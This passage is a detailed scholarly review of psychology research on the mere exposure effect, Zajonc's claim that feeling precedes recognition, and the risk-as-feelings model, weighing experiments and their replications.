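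Each of 24 new participants looked down a viewing tunnel at a screen while the octagons from one set flashed up five times each in random order. The experimenters warned them that they would not really be able to see anything, but asked them to pay close attention and acknowledge each flash. The participants then saw ten pairs of octagons, each pair for one second. Each pair contained an old shape and a new one, and participants had to say which they liked better and which they had seen before. Half judged liking for all ten pairs before judging recognition, and half did the reverse.

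Participants picked the old shape 48 per cent of the time when asked which one they had seen, and 60 per cent of the time when asked which one they liked. Sixteen of the 24 liked the old shape in more than half of their ten pairs, but only five recognised it in more than half. Guessing alone would put about nine people above half on either question, because someone who picks at random has about a 38 per cent chance of choosing more than five old shapes from ten pairs. Seventeen people picked more old shapes when asked about liking than when asked about recognition, and four picked fewer.

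The participants also rated how sure they were of each answer, from 1 for a guess to 3 for certainty. When judging which shape they liked, they chose the old one 48 per cent of the time when guessing, 63 per cent when half-sure and 60 per cent when sure. Their confidence about recognition was not related to accuracy in this way, as they were right 49 per cent of the time when half-sure and 45 per cent when sure. Having seen the old shapes before seems to have influenced which shapes they liked without helping them recognise those shapes.

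Participants were also much more confident overall about which shape they liked than about which was old, averaging 2.29 against 1.60. Zajonc took this as evidence against theories in which a judgement of novelty comes before liking, since people should then be surer of the novelty. A simpler explanation is that nobody can be wrong about what they like. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc tested this by telling another group that art critics had rated the octagons, and by asking that group which shape seemed more familiar instead of which was old. Confidence averaged 2.41 for aesthetic value and 2.01 for familiarity. Zajonc called these changes quite small, but the gap fell from 0.69 to 0.40, so fear of being wrong could account for a good part of the original difference.

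The results on speed are weaker. People took an average of 2.76 seconds to choose the shape they liked and 2.97 seconds to choose the one they recognised. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, who first reported the experiment in *Science*, wrote that the difference was not significant. In "Preferences Need No Inferences", published the same month, Zajonc described it as of borderline significance and included it in his evidence. A difference of a fifth of a second in a choice that takes nearly three seconds is weak evidence about which process started first.

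### From two scores to two systems

If the scores are accurate, the flashes left some trace, and the trace affected the choice of a favourite more than it affected recognition. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation between two tasks. Zajonc conceded this, but he also treated the result as a sign that affect and cognition are partly separate systems, which the scores support only with additional premises.

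One premise is that recognition was at chance. The 24 participants made 240 recognition choices, so the observed 48 per cent has a margin of error of about six points, and their true rate could have been 53 per cent. The octagons also appeared without a mask, a second pattern shown after the first to cut short its processing. Zajonc acknowledged this when he remarked that any effect at one millisecond was somewhat surprising.

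The inference also requires that a single system would have affected both tasks equally. But a letter that moves the needle of a postal scale will not move that of a bathroom scale, although both instruments respond to the same weight. Suppose the flashes gave each old octagon a little extra strength d in a single memory, and that people read this strength with a random error of size σ whenever they compare two shapes. They will then choose the old shape with probability

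P = Φ(d / σ√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For P to be 60 per cent, d / σ√2 must be about 0.25. If the error is five times as large when people try to recognise a shape as when they say which they like, the ratio falls to 0.05 and P falls to 52 per cent. A score of 48 per cent in 240 choices would then be unremarkable.

Recognition may be the less sensitive task because someone who has to say which of two similar octagons she saw may look for a detail she remembers, such as a notch in one side, and a one-millisecond flash will not have given her one. If she is asked only which she likes, she looks at the whole shape. In 1986 George Bonanno and Neil Stillings tested people who had seen polygons flash by. People chose the old shape 66 per cent of the time when asked which they preferred, and 45 per cent when asked which they had seen. Others, who were asked which shape seemed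 familiar or "popped out" at them without trying to recognise it, chose the old one 63 per cent of the time. Judging a shape familiar expresses no liking, yet it was almost as sensitive as preference. This suggests that the results for liking and recognition differed in the octagon experiment because of how people searched their memory, rather than because one answer concerned feeling.

A change that raised one score and lowered the other would be harder to explain with a single memory of varying strength. Berry, Ward and Shanks (2017), in *Does Study Duration Have Opposite Effects on Recognition and Repetition Priming*, looked for such a reversal between recognition and priming, a change in how people respond to something because they have recently encountered it. In seven experiments, they varied how long people studied each item from 40 to 2,250 milliseconds. Longer study improved recognition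 every time, while priming either did not change detectably or improved by less. A single memory can produce either pattern.

Even a true reversal would show only that two processes are involved. To call one of them affective, Zajonc needed a reason to think that one was feeling and the other thought, and his own paper describes a dissociation that need not be between the two. Anthony Marcel flashed up either a word or a blank, followed by a mask, and gradually shortened the exposure. People first lost the ability to tell whether a word had appeared, then to judge which of two words looked more like it, and last to judge which was closer in meaning. These results don't show that understanding meaning is independent of cognition. Zajonc suggested that the judgements of meaning might have relied on feeling, since so much of what words mean is emotional, and he and Moreland were testing this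 when he wrote.

"Recognition" can mean remembering that one has seen a thing before or identifying what it is, and the octagon experiment tested only the first. During the test the octagons were in plain view for a second, so participants could see their shapes clearly but could not remember whether they had seen them earlier. If the result holds, it shows that liking need not depend on a conscious memory of earlier exposure, which is enough to refute Titchener's explanation. It does not show that liking arises before people have perceived the thing they like.

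### Ease of processing

The main rival explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. A person who has seen an octagon before, however briefly, processes it slightly more easily the next time. She notices the ease but not its source, so when asked which shape she likes, she takes the ease as a sign that she likes this one. If asked instead which shape seemed familiar, she might take it as a sign of familiarity, which would explain why Bonanno and Stillings obtained similar scores for the two questions.

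The fluency account implies that people should discount the ease of processing a picture when they know where that ease comes from. Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino tested this by telling some participants that they had already seen all of the test shapes, and others that all of the shapes were new. The exposure effect was weaker in people who thought they had seen every shape than in those who thought they had seen none. The account also implies that anything that makes a picture easier to process should make people like it more, whether or not they have seen it before. In *Neurophysiological evidence that perceptions of fluency produce mere exposure effects*, Addante and Leynes varied the clarity of images while recording electrical responses in the brain. They kept clarity constant within blocks of trials in one experiment and varied it at random in another, and concluded that people's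 perception of fluency produces the exposure effect.

Other evidence counts against the idea that people mistake a neutral sensation of fluency for whatever the question is about. If they did, they should pick the shape they had seen before when asked which one they dislike. *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect* (2015) cites several experiments in which they did not, and others in which the exposure effect did not shrink when people became more aware of the fluency. The latter findings conflict with Bornstein and D'Agostino's results. In the 2015 study itself, anxious people showed a smaller exposure effect, and fluency appeared to be unrelated to it.

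The finding about dislike can be reconciled with the fluency account if ease is itself mildly pleasant, so that people don't need to interpret it. This matters for Zajonc's subtitle, because taking ease as evidence of liking is arguably an unconscious inference, while simply enjoying ease is not. The ease of seeing an octagon also fits Zajonc's description of "preferenda", but experimenters can manipulate it, unlike preferenda.

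In *Mere Exposure* (2001), Zajonc argued that neither recognition memory nor perceptual fluency could explain the mere-exposure effect, and pointed out that it occurs across cultures and species and even before birth. He suggested treating repeated exposure as a form of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate one thing with another. Here the animal would associate a stimulus with the absence of bad consequences. That explains why an animal might come to approach what it has often met, and it requires no reasoning. The animal must still learn and remember the association, so on this account liking depends on learning but not on conscious recognition.

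### What later experiments found

Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, combined the results of the studies published in the 20 years after Zajonc's monograph. Repetition increased liking more for things people saw for less than a second than for things they saw for longer, and substantially more for things they perceived without awareness than for things they perceived consciously. These results fit Zajonc's view, but they come from comparing different experiments, which varied in much besides awareness. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) therefore tested the difference directly, using shapes and photographs shown for either 5 or 500 milliseconds. With 500-millisecond exposures, people recognised the pictures better the more often they had seen them, but with 5-millisecond exposures they did not. Liking rose with repetition in both cases, but more after the short exposures.

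This is the kind of reversal that Berry and colleagues looked for, because longer exposure raised recognition but weakened the effect on liking. Discounting could explain it within the fluency account, because people who know they have seen a picture can attribute its ease of processing to that. Boredom could also explain it. But the result is in doubt. Ben Newell and David Shanks ran three similar experiments in 2007 with exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds. People liked old items better than new ones only after the most frequent and longest exposures, when they also recognised them best. In 1993, Fox and Burns had also run three experiments, reported in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, and found no rise in liking for things that people did not recognise.

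De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, criticised how earlier researchers had measured awareness. A recognition test given after the exposures measures memory, and a person may see a shape clearly and then forget it. De Zilva's team instead asked participants after every exposure whether they had seen anything. They hid the pictures with continuous flash suppression, which shows a picture to one eye while rapidly changing patterns flash in the other. People usually see only the patterns, and can look at a picture for a whole second without noticing it. In the comparison condition the picture appeared to both eyes, which kept the exposure time equal across conditions. Bornstein and D'Agostino had not done this.

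In their first experiment, 1,005 students were shown meaningless contours up to 20 times. Liking rose slightly with repetition for contours the students saw, by 0.17 standard deviations on the usual measure, and by a negligible 0.02 for those they did not see. The difference between the two was not significant, so this experiment is largely inconclusive. In the second experiment, which used faces and 240 students, the effects were 0.86 for faces they saw and 0.06 for faces they did not. The difference was significant among the 65 students with complete data for both kinds of face. Trial-by-trial reports showed that 36 per cent of the students in the first experiment and 64 per cent in the second had noticed at least one picture they were not supposed to see, which an ordinary recognition test would have missed.

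These results weaken the case for an exposure effect without awareness, but flash suppression may block more than awareness. It may stop the processing of a picture too early for the exposure to affect later liking, whereas a one-millisecond flash of a high-contrast shape might be processed further. De Zilva and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the conflict between the two methods as far from resolved.

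Part of the disagreement is about whether "unrecognised" means seen and forgotten or never noticed. Stafford and Grimes (2012) placed test images in Stafford's first-year psychology lectures and tested more than 200 students weeks later. The students preferred the images they had seen, whether or not they could pick them out as old. This agrees with Matlin and with Moreland and Zajonc, who also showed their stimuli openly. But the preference was stronger for images that the students recognised, and mistaken recognition raised it as well. These results contradict Bornstein's view that recognition weakens the effect, and fit Titchener's view that recognition produces the liking.

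Psychologists have also studied the effect when people are fully aware of what they see. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. Liking rose with repetition and then fell, in an inverted U, for visual material but not for sounds, and for ratings that people gave after seeing everything. They concluded that no existing model adequately explains the pattern. The decline helps explain why a repeated joke stops being funny. A 2026 paper on photographs, *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, notes that ratings tend to decline when people rate pictures continuously as they reappear, whereas exposure experiments usually delay the ratings until a separate phase.

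Some recent experiments have found no effect even with faces that people could see clearly. Chow and co-workers (2022) ran four online experiments with younger and older adults, and their analysis favoured no effect of exposure. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the result stayed the same when the team excluded people who had paid poor attention to the photographs. Both age groups preferred younger faces, so the procedure could detect a preference. In a 2024 study, *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, people who had just meditated rated faces they had seen before higher than new ones, about 4.6 against 4.3. A control group that had not meditated rated old and new faces almost identically, at 4.27 and 4.30. The mere exposure effect is probably real, given how many experiments have found it, but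 it is less dependable than Zajonc's description suggests.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the octagon experiment in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest recent work, a conference poster titled *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) exposed 204 people to a new stimulus either 30 times or not at all, without their awareness. Only those who had been exposed to it could accurately predict their own implicit evaluation of it, as measured by an indirect test. This suggests that unnoticed exposure affects people's attitudes, but the abstract gives no comparison of liking with recognition. To show that recognition was within two percentage points of chance, a replication using ten pairs of shapes per person, as Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc did, would need about 250 participants, roughly ten times as many as they had.

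## Whether feeling comes before identification

The octagon experiment did not settle whether a person can like or fear a thing before knowing what it is. Testing this means timing two private mental events, the feeling and the identification, that both happen within a fraction of a second.

### What a fair comparison requires

Nakashima's 1909 results contradicted Wundt more strongly than Zajonc's account suggests. According to Franikowski's 2023 dissertation, *Semantic or Affective Primacy?*, which revived this line of work, Nakashima's participants consistently made "cognitive" judgements sooner than they noticed a feeling. Zajonc's remedy for the unequal difficulty of the two judgements was to choose the stimuli in advance, so that people need as large a difference between two hues to tell them apart as to prefer one.

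Equal difficulty is only part of the problem, because a key press records more than the event of interest. The reaction time is

RT = t + d + m

where t is the moment at which the feeling or the recognition arises, d is the time the person needs to settle on an answer, and m is the time the finger takes to move. Suppose a feeling about a photograph arises after 150 milliseconds and recognition of the dog in it after 200. If people need 400 milliseconds to settle whether they like the picture and 300 to settle that it shows a dog, they will press the "like" key 50 milliseconds later, although the feeling came 50 milliseconds earlier.

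Judging that a thing is pleasant also differs from feeling pleasure. Someone who has met many puppies can report from memory that they are pleasant, just as she can report that they have four legs. Franikowski cites a 2017 study by Itkes and colleagues in which people saw the same emotional pictures many times. Their reported feelings, facial muscle responses and heart-rate changes all weakened, but they still judged the pictures as pleasant or unpleasant as before. So someone who quickly judges a thing "good" may only be recalling a stored fact.

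### Smiles and scowls shown for four milliseconds

Murphy and Zajonc tried to avoid the problem of timing answers. They reasoned that if people register good and bad sooner than other qualities, a smile shown too briefly for people to register anything else should still influence a judgement.

In their first experiment, 32 students rated how much they liked 45 unfamiliar Chinese characters on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten of the characters appeared twice, once after a photograph of someone smiling and once after a photograph of the same person scowling. For half of the students, the face (the prime) appeared for only 4 milliseconds before the character replaced and masked it. For the others, it appeared for one second, and they knew to rate only the character. The remaining characters followed polygons or had no prime.

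Murphy and Zajonc then repeated the procedure with other judgements and primes, using 32 new students each time. Students rated whether the character stood for something good or bad, whether it stood for a large or small object, how symmetrical it was, and whether it stood for something feminine. The table gives the average ratings.

| Judgement | Primes | After 4 milliseconds | After 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
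| Liking | Smiling / scowling face | 3.46 / 2.70 | 3.02 / 3.28 |
| Good rather than bad | Smiling / scowling face | 3.28 / 2.61 | 2.84 / 2.77 |
| Large rather than small | Large / small shape | 3.93 / 3.87 | 4.01 / 3.05 |
| Symmetrical | Symmetrical / irregular shape | 2.09 / 2.13 | 2.28 / 2.09 |
| Feminine | Female / male face | 2.67 / 2.66 | 3.19 / 2.74 |

Primes showing smiles or scowls shifted the ratings reliably only when the students reported seeing nothing, whereas primes that varied in size, symmetry or sex did so only when the students could see them clearly.

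To explain why a smile loses its effect once people can see it, Murphy and Zajonc proposed that a one-second view dilutes the first reaction. The viewer also notices hair, complexion and attractiveness, which can conflict with the expression, as when a handsome man scowls. They checked this by comparing the three most attractive faces with the three least attractive. After a one-second view, the good-or-bad rating averaged 3.81 for characters that followed attractive smiling faces and 2.31 for those that followed unattractive scowling ones. After a 4-millisecond view, attractiveness made no difference. Murphy and Zajonc acknowledged that they had devised this comparison after the fact, using a handful of faces they had not chosen for their looks.

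They also suggested that a feeling without a known source can attach to whatever comes next, as in free-floating anxiety. A student who sees the scowl knows it caused her reaction and can keep her reaction separate from the character.

To check whether the students had seen the flashed faces, Murphy and Zajonc gave them a 12-trial test after each experiment. On each trial, students had to choose which of two faces had just flashed up, and they did no better than chance. But the two faces always had the same expression, so the test could not detect whether students had picked up the expression itself. In a final experiment with 64 students, Murphy and Zajonc also used pairs with different expressions. Students chose correctly an average of 7.19 times out of 12 when one face smiled and the other scowled, and 5.47 times when the expressions matched. Whether the two faces were of the same sex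 made no difference.

Murphy and Zajonc took this as further evidence that affect comes first, but it also means that the students had some information about whether the face was smiling or scowling. Someone whose brain classified the flash as "smile" and only then reacted to it would have produced the same scores. Murphy and Zajonc replied that, if so, brief shapes and brief male and female faces should have worked too. Their reply has some force, but there were only 16 students at each exposure, and a large circle is only distantly related to the idea that an unknown character means "house".

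An earlier result of Murphy's limits what the effect could show even if it is real. In 1990 she found that people could tell briefly shown happy faces from angry, fearful, disgusted or sad ones, but could not tell the four negative expressions from one another. She and Zajonc inferred that fear or anger proper may need some cognitive appraisal, a substantial concession to Lazarus.

Other laboratories have had trouble replicating the central finding. Ogawa and Suzuki's *An examination of the subliminal affective priming effect* (1998) reports four experiments on the same design, with 190 participants. Visible faces strongly influenced the ratings and hidden ones did not, the reverse of the original result. Two of the experiments concentrated on the brief exposure and controlled for the size of the primes, the pauses between trials and the repetition of characters, but neither showed an effect.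 According to Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), a critical blog post, the psychologist Keith Payne developed the affect misattribution procedure, a popular test of attitudes in which people rate Chinese characters after seeing pictures, because he could not replicate a key finding of Murphy and Zajonc's. However, Piotr Winkielman and colleagues did report that hidden happy faces raised ratings of characters.

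Lähteenmäki and colleagues (2015) objected more generally that earlier studies of hidden affect had not checked on each trial whether participants saw anything, or compared affective processing with other processing of the same pictures. Franikowski reports that when Lähteenmäki's team used more sensitive checks, people could reliably judge pictures as pleasant or unpleasant only at exposures long enough for them to recognise the objects at least partly. Researchers still disagree about how to measure awareness. *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?* (Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer, 2025) examines one common method, a scale on which participants rate how clearly they saw something. The hidden-smile effect may exist, but it is too unreliable to show whether feeling comes before identification.

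### The short route to the amygdala

Murphy and Zajonc also appealed to anatomy. On the usual view, signals from the eyes and ears go to the thalamus, a relay station, and then to the sensory areas of the cortex, which identify what was seen or heard. Joseph LeDoux and his co-workers found a shortcut in rats. It runs from the thalamus to the amygdala, a structure important in learned fear, and crosses only one synapse. Murphy and Zajonc wrote that the amygdala can respond as much as 40 milliseconds before the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and that this wiring "allows us to like something even without knowing what it is".

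The amygdala reacts before the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, but this doesn't show whether it reacts before a person identifies what they see. Most of that identification happens in the visual cortex, so the amygdala should be compared with the visual cortex instead.

LeDoux, Romanski and Xagoraris provided stronger evidence in 1989, when they destroyed the visual cortex of rats and found that the animals could still learn that a light meant a shock. A rat can evidently learn to fear something it sees without using the part of the brain that identifies objects.

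How far this applies to people depends on what the short route can distinguish. In their review of the neural evidence, *Semantic Processing Precedes Affect Retrieval*, Storbeck, Robinson and McCourt (2006) point out that LeDoux's rats only had to tell light from dark. An animal appears to need its sensory cortex to tell apart two similar stimuli, such as a high tone that signals a shock and a low one that does not. People in Zajonc's experiments responded to faces, words and ideographs, which are much harder to tell apart than light and dark. Storbeck and Clore (2007) add that even in rats the route may matter only when the cortex is damaged, and doubt that it is important for human emotion.

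Storbeck and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers disrupted the cortical route in monkeys by temporarily cooling the inferior temporal cortex. This late stage of visual processing responds to particular objects whatever their size or angle. After the cooling, the monkeys were poor at choosing rewarding objects, such as bananas, over unrewarding ones, such as baseballs. This is good evidence that a monkey needs to identify a banana to want it. An animal may not need to identify a sudden movement in the grass to react to it, since it only has to distinguish movement from stillness. The short route therefore fits Zajonc's rabbit example much better than his Camembert example.

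Both sides cite Bauer's 1984 paper on people who cannot recognise faces. Murphy and Zajonc note that such patients sweat slightly more when they see the faces of people they used to know, although they cannot say who the people are. Storbeck and colleagues discuss one patient, LF, who had lost the connections between his inferior temporal cortex and his amygdala. Pictures of nude women no longer aroused him, though spoken erotic stories still did. However, he showed the mere exposure effect for things he saw. Together, the cases suggest that a faint response to familiarity can survive without recognition, while a strong response to what a picture shows cannot.

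Evidence from healthy human brains is less direct. In 2002 Pessoa, Kastner and Ungerleider scanned people who were looking at faces. The amygdala responded more to fearful faces than to neutral ones when people had attention to spare, but the difference vanished when they also had to do a demanding task with shapes. The amygdala's response to fearful faces is therefore less automatic than the idea of a fast, separate pathway suggests. However, this kind of scanning tracks blood flow over seconds and cannot time events to the millisecond. Fried, MacDonald and Wilson recorded from single neurons in the human amygdala in 1997. According to Storbeck and colleagues' summary, the cells responded to the expression on a face but not to whether the face was new. This does not establish when the amygdala registers the expression.

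The available timings cannot be compared directly because they come from three species and two senses. Sounds can reach a rat's amygdala within 20 milliseconds. In monkeys, some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex tell faces from other shapes within about 50 milliseconds, and in people the brain's electrical responses to different kinds of picture start to differ after 70 to 80 milliseconds. Storbeck and colleagues rely more on the finding that the inferior temporal cortex distinguishes objects without distinguishing good from bad, and sends its output to the amygdala and other regions. They infer that the brain must identify a thing before it can evaluate it.

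They also argue that feeling without identification would be of little use. A walker in a national park who registers only that something is bad does not know whether to run from it, freeze or swat it, because the right response depends on whether it is a bear or a mosquito. This is a fair point about choosing an action, but the feeling alone could still be useful if it made the walker stop and look.

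Storbeck and colleagues accept that people can have preferences for an object without consciously "knowing what it is," in Zajonc's phrase. But they also allow that the brain may identify things unconsciously, and on their account the visual cortex would have identified the object before the preference formed.

### Experiments in which recognition wins

In *Semantic Categorization Precedes Affective Evaluation of Visual Scenes*, Nummenmaa, Hyönä and Calvo (2010) measured eye movements, which are faster than key presses. Two scenes flashed up, one on either side of participants' gaze, and participants moved their eyes to the target as fast as they could. The target was a pleasant or unpleasant scene in one task and a scene containing an animal in the other. Participants did both in under 220 milliseconds, but they always found the animal sooner. They were also faster to categorise a scene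 than to evaluate it when a single scene appeared straight ahead and they pressed keys, and they needed a shorter exposure to do so.

Zajonc's objection to Nakashima applies here too. Most animals have eyes, limbs and a rounded outline, while pleasant scenes such as a baby, a beach and a wedding cake have almost nothing visible in common, so they may be harder to find. Nummenmaa and colleagues partly met this objection by using narrower categories as well as broad ones, and people were still faster at categorising than at evaluating. Calvo, Avero and Nummenmaa (2011), in *Primacy of emotional vs. semantic scene recognition in peripheral vision*, also found that recognition came first, but they acknowledged that there is no universal answer, since some cognition, such as abstract reasoning, is bound to come after affect.

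Nummenmaa and colleagues concluded that evaluation requires recognition, but speed alone cannot show this. Feeling could always come after recognition without depending on it, so their conclusion needs evidence that blocking or delaying recognition also blocks or delays feeling.

*Time will tell object categorization and emotional engagement* reports two experiments that scrambled photographs by varying amounts and measured the late positive potential, a slow electrical brain response that is larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. With the heaviest scrambling, people could only guess what kind of scene they saw, and the difference in response disappeared. With milder scrambling they were right more than 80 per cent of the time, and the difference returned, but only after 800 milliseconds. These results would be expected if affect depends on recognition, but also if both depend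 on the same visual detail, since scrambling destroys shapes that a fast affective process would need too.

Franikowski made the most careful attempt to time the feeling itself, in eight experiments with pictures of objects such as kittens, spiders and mouldy food. In some, two blue bars appeared around the picture at varying moments. Participants said whether they had recognised the object before or after the bars appeared and, in another block, whether they had felt pleasure or displeasure before or after. The moment at which the bars seemed simultaneous with the recognition or feeling gave an estimate of its timing that excluded the time taken to press a key. In other experiments, participants read the time off a spot moving round the picture or pressed a key as fast as possible.

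Recognition came before feeling with every method. In the experiments that used bars or the spot, the average gap was 117 milliseconds. People who recognised objects later also tended to have the feeling later, with a correlation of 0.50. When Franikowski blurred the pictures slightly, both recognition and feeling came later, and the delay in recognition accounted for part of the delay in feeling. Judgements that a thing was pleasant came after recognition but before the reported feeling. This confirms that Nummenmaa and colleagues, who asked for such judgements, had timed something other than the feeling.

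Franikowski also gave some pictures false colours, which made the feelings weaker. People recognised the objects as quickly as before but reported the feelings later. He had predicted this, and it fits the view that recognition is only one of the causes of affect. It also raises a doubt about the 117 milliseconds, because if a weaker feeling takes longer to notice, the reported onset depends partly on how quickly a feeling grows strong enough to report. A reaction might start faintly before recognition and reach awareness after it, and Zajonc always said that early affect was weak and vague. The experiments are strong evidence against a conscious feeling that precedes recognition, at least for photographs of everyday things, but much weaker evidence against an unnoticed one.

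### How the task changes the order

Lai, Hagoort and Casasanto (2012), in *Affective Primacy vs. Cognitive Primacy*, suspected that neither feeling nor identification always comes first. They asked Dutch students to judge photographs as pleasant or unpleasant in one block and as indoor or outdoor scenes in another. Words such as "bunny", "cockroach", "princess" and "murderer" appeared at random among the photographs. Half of the students judged whether each word was positive or negative, and the other half judged whether it named an animal or a human. Both groups saw the same photographs and answered the same questions about them.

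Students judged a photograph's pleasantness faster than its setting, by 132 milliseconds if they were also evaluating words and by 36 if they were sorting words into animals and humans. The effect of the word task was not significant in the more cautious of two analyses. In a second experiment, the words became the targets, and which judgment was faster depended on the photograph task. Students who were evaluating photographs judged whether a word was positive faster than whether it named an animal, while students who were sorting photographs by setting did the opposite. The first of these differences was also not significant in the more cautious analysis.

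Lai and colleagues called the debate "ill-posed" because their students evaluated scenes faster than they categorised them, while Nummenmaa's participants did the reverse. But the two teams asked about different categories. A student might well recognise a birthday party and enjoy it before considering whether the photograph was taken indoors. The photograph results therefore show that affect can come before some classifications, which both sides can accept. The results for words are more telling, because the faster of two judgements about the same words became the slower one when the surrounding task changed.

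Storbeck and Robinson (2004), in *Preferences and Inferences in Encoding Visual Objects*, found something similar with priming. They briefly showed one word or picture before another and varied whether the two shared a category and whether they shared a value, meaning both were good or both were bad. Sharing a category affected people's responses, but sharing a value did not, even when the task was to evaluate. Shared value had an effect only when all the words came from a single category, so that category no longer distinguished them.

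Results like these are hard to reconcile with Zajonc's view that a separate affective system runs ahead of cognition. Storbeck and Clore argue that affect and cognition are interdependent. Even if they are, one can still precede the other on a given occasion. A woman afraid of dogs may notice the leash in a stranger's hand because she is afraid, recognise the dog because she has looked at the leash, and become more afraid because she has recognised the dog. Whether feeling or identification came first depends on where in the sequence one starts.

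### What "first" can mean

Suppose a hiker sees a curved stick. A crude alarm begins in her brain after 60 milliseconds, and her visual cortex classifies the shape as a stick after 150. If she jumps back at 250 milliseconds, the alarm began first and also caused her to jump. If the classification cancels the alarm and she walks on, the alarm still began first but didn't influence her behaviour. The same anatomy is consistent with both outcomes, so a shorter path to the amygdala would show that affect can begin before identification, but it wouldn't be enough to explain why people jump, buy, or refuse to fly.

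Affect could also arise without any identification, whether it comes quickly or slowly. A man may feel uneasy in a house because of a faint smell of gas that he never identifies, and the unease may take ten minutes to build. LeDoux's rats are the best example, since they learned to fear a light despite having no visual cortex. For human responses to pictures, the evidence mostly suggests that feeling depends on identification, provided that identification includes the unconscious kind. If it means only conscious recognition, even Storbeck and colleagues accept that feeling can occur without it.

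The process that influences a response first may not be the fastest or the most independent. Murphy and Zajonc's students saw the character for two seconds, and any race between feeling and identification was over well before that time was up. Their ratings could show that a smile had an effect, but not that the effect began early.

Decisions about risk usually take far longer. The nervous traveller knew he was afraid of the aeroplane days before he had to buy a ticket, so a lead of a tenth of a second for either feeling or identification cannot explain why he drove. His choice depended on how strong his fear was when he decided, and on whether it changed with his estimate of the danger.

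## Risk as feelings: when fear and the assessment of risk diverge

The nervous traveller can have two kinds of feeling about his flight. If he looks at the booking page and calmly predicts that he will be terrified on board, the terror is an anticipated emotion, one he expects to feel later. If his stomach tightens as he looks at the page, his fear is an anticipatory emotion, one he feels now about something that may happen. Loewenstein and colleagues drew this distinction because theories of choice that included emotion at all had nearly always included only the anticipated kind.

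An anticipated emotion is a prediction, so a person can weigh it like any other outcome without feeling anything. When a traveller is deciding whether to buy a ticket, even the week of dread that would follow the purchase is only an anticipated emotion. The tightening in his stomach as he decides may stop him from buying the ticket even if he never thinks about that week.

The emotions people feel while choosing and those they expect to feel afterwards usually go together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Schlösser and co-workers tried to do so in experiments that *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* summarises. Before students chose between $5 and a coin flip for $10, the researchers asked how they felt at that moment about choosing each option, and how they would feel after each possible result. Their present feelings predicted their choices independently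 of the feelings they expected and the probabilities they had in mind. However, a student who has already decided to take the $5 will probably say she feels good about taking it, so her answer may partly reflect her decision.

### The model and its two contested claims

Loewenstein and colleagues proposed that people respond to a risk in two ways at once. They evaluate how good or bad the outcomes are and how likely, as in the standard account, and they also have a feeling such as worry or dread. The feeling depends partly on the evaluation, but also on things that hardly enter into it, such as how vividly people can picture the outcome, how soon it will come and what mood they were already in. The feeling also affects the evaluation, and the two together produce what people do. Their diagram ends in "behavior" where the standard account has "decision", because a driver who stamps on the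 brake in a skid has not decided anything in the usual sense.

Since feeling and evaluation affect each other, a small alarm can grow. Johnson and Tversky found in 1983 that people who had read a sad newspaper article gave higher estimates of the risk from floods, disease and other causes of death than people who had read a happy one. Suppose that each unit of judged danger adds b units of fear, and each unit of fear adds d units of judged danger. An event that would raise fear by one unit on its own will then raise it by

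1 / (1 − bd)

If b and d are both 0.5, the total is 1.33. If both are 0.9, it is about 5.3, and if bd reaches 1, fear has no stable level. Loewenstein and colleagues described this loop in words and used it to explain panics in which public concern rises sharply and then collapses while the risk stays the same. Their evidence is mostly case studies, which can show that fear spread but not how much of it came from the loop.

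Loewenstein and colleagues thought few people would dispute that evaluations cause feelings, or that feelings influence evaluations. They considered two other parts of the model more controversial. One is the claim, taken from Zajonc, that feelings can arise without cognitive mediation. The other is that evaluations affect behaviour partly through feelings, so that someone who judges a risk to be serious avoids it partly because the judgement frightens him.

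"Risk as Feelings" cites Zajonc's experiments and LeDoux's short route to the amygdala as evidence that feelings can arise without cognitive mediation. It also cites reports of panic, with no obvious thought behind it, from people injected with procaine, a local anaesthetic. Patients describe forebodings when researchers electrically stimulate brain regions involved in fear, and one said, "Somebody is now chasing me". These reports show that fear can begin without any thought of danger, but they are less informative about the fear of a risk, since the patients were not facing one.

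Loewenstein and colleagues went further than they needed to when they described the emotional influences in their model as "not cortically mediated". Suppose that a person's evaluation E depends on the probability p and the severity x of an outcome, while fear F depends on p, x and the time t until the outcome:

E = f(p, x)
F = g(p, x, t)

As a risky event gets closer, fear of it can rise while the assessment of its risk stays the same. The argument that the two diverge does not depend on how fast the fear arose or which part of the brain produced it.

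In most of the team's examples, fear requires a good deal of thought. A student who has promised to tell a joke to her class next week has to understand the promise, remember it and imagine the audience before she can be afraid. Her fear may still grow as the day approaches, even if she expects the joke to go no worse than before. Lazarus could accept this and say that she appraises a near threat differently from a distant one. The finding that people recognise pictures before they report feelings about them is therefore weak evidence against the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. The hypothesis would be false if fear and evaluation always responded to the same things in the same way.

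### Vividness

Nisbett and Ross compared two reports of a death. In one, Jack suffers fatal injuries in a car accident. In the other, a lorry rolls onto his car and crushes his skull. Jack dies in both, but the second report is much more upsetting. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people react emotionally to a mental picture of an outcome, so a description that produces a clearer picture should produce more fear.

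Loewenstein and colleagues' best-known example concerns flight insurance. In 1993, Johnson, Hershey and co-workers found that people would pay more for a policy covering death from "terrorist acts" than for one covering death from "all possible causes". The broader policy cannot be worth less, because it covers terrorism along with every other cause. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that "terrorist" brings a frightening scene to mind and "all possible causes" does not.

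But the scene may have raised the price without frightening anyone. People who read "all possible causes" may not think of terrorism, and so judge death on the flight less likely than they would if reminded of a particular way to die. They would then be calculating sensibly from a bad estimate, which the standard account allows. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask people how likely they thought each kind of death was and how much they feared it.

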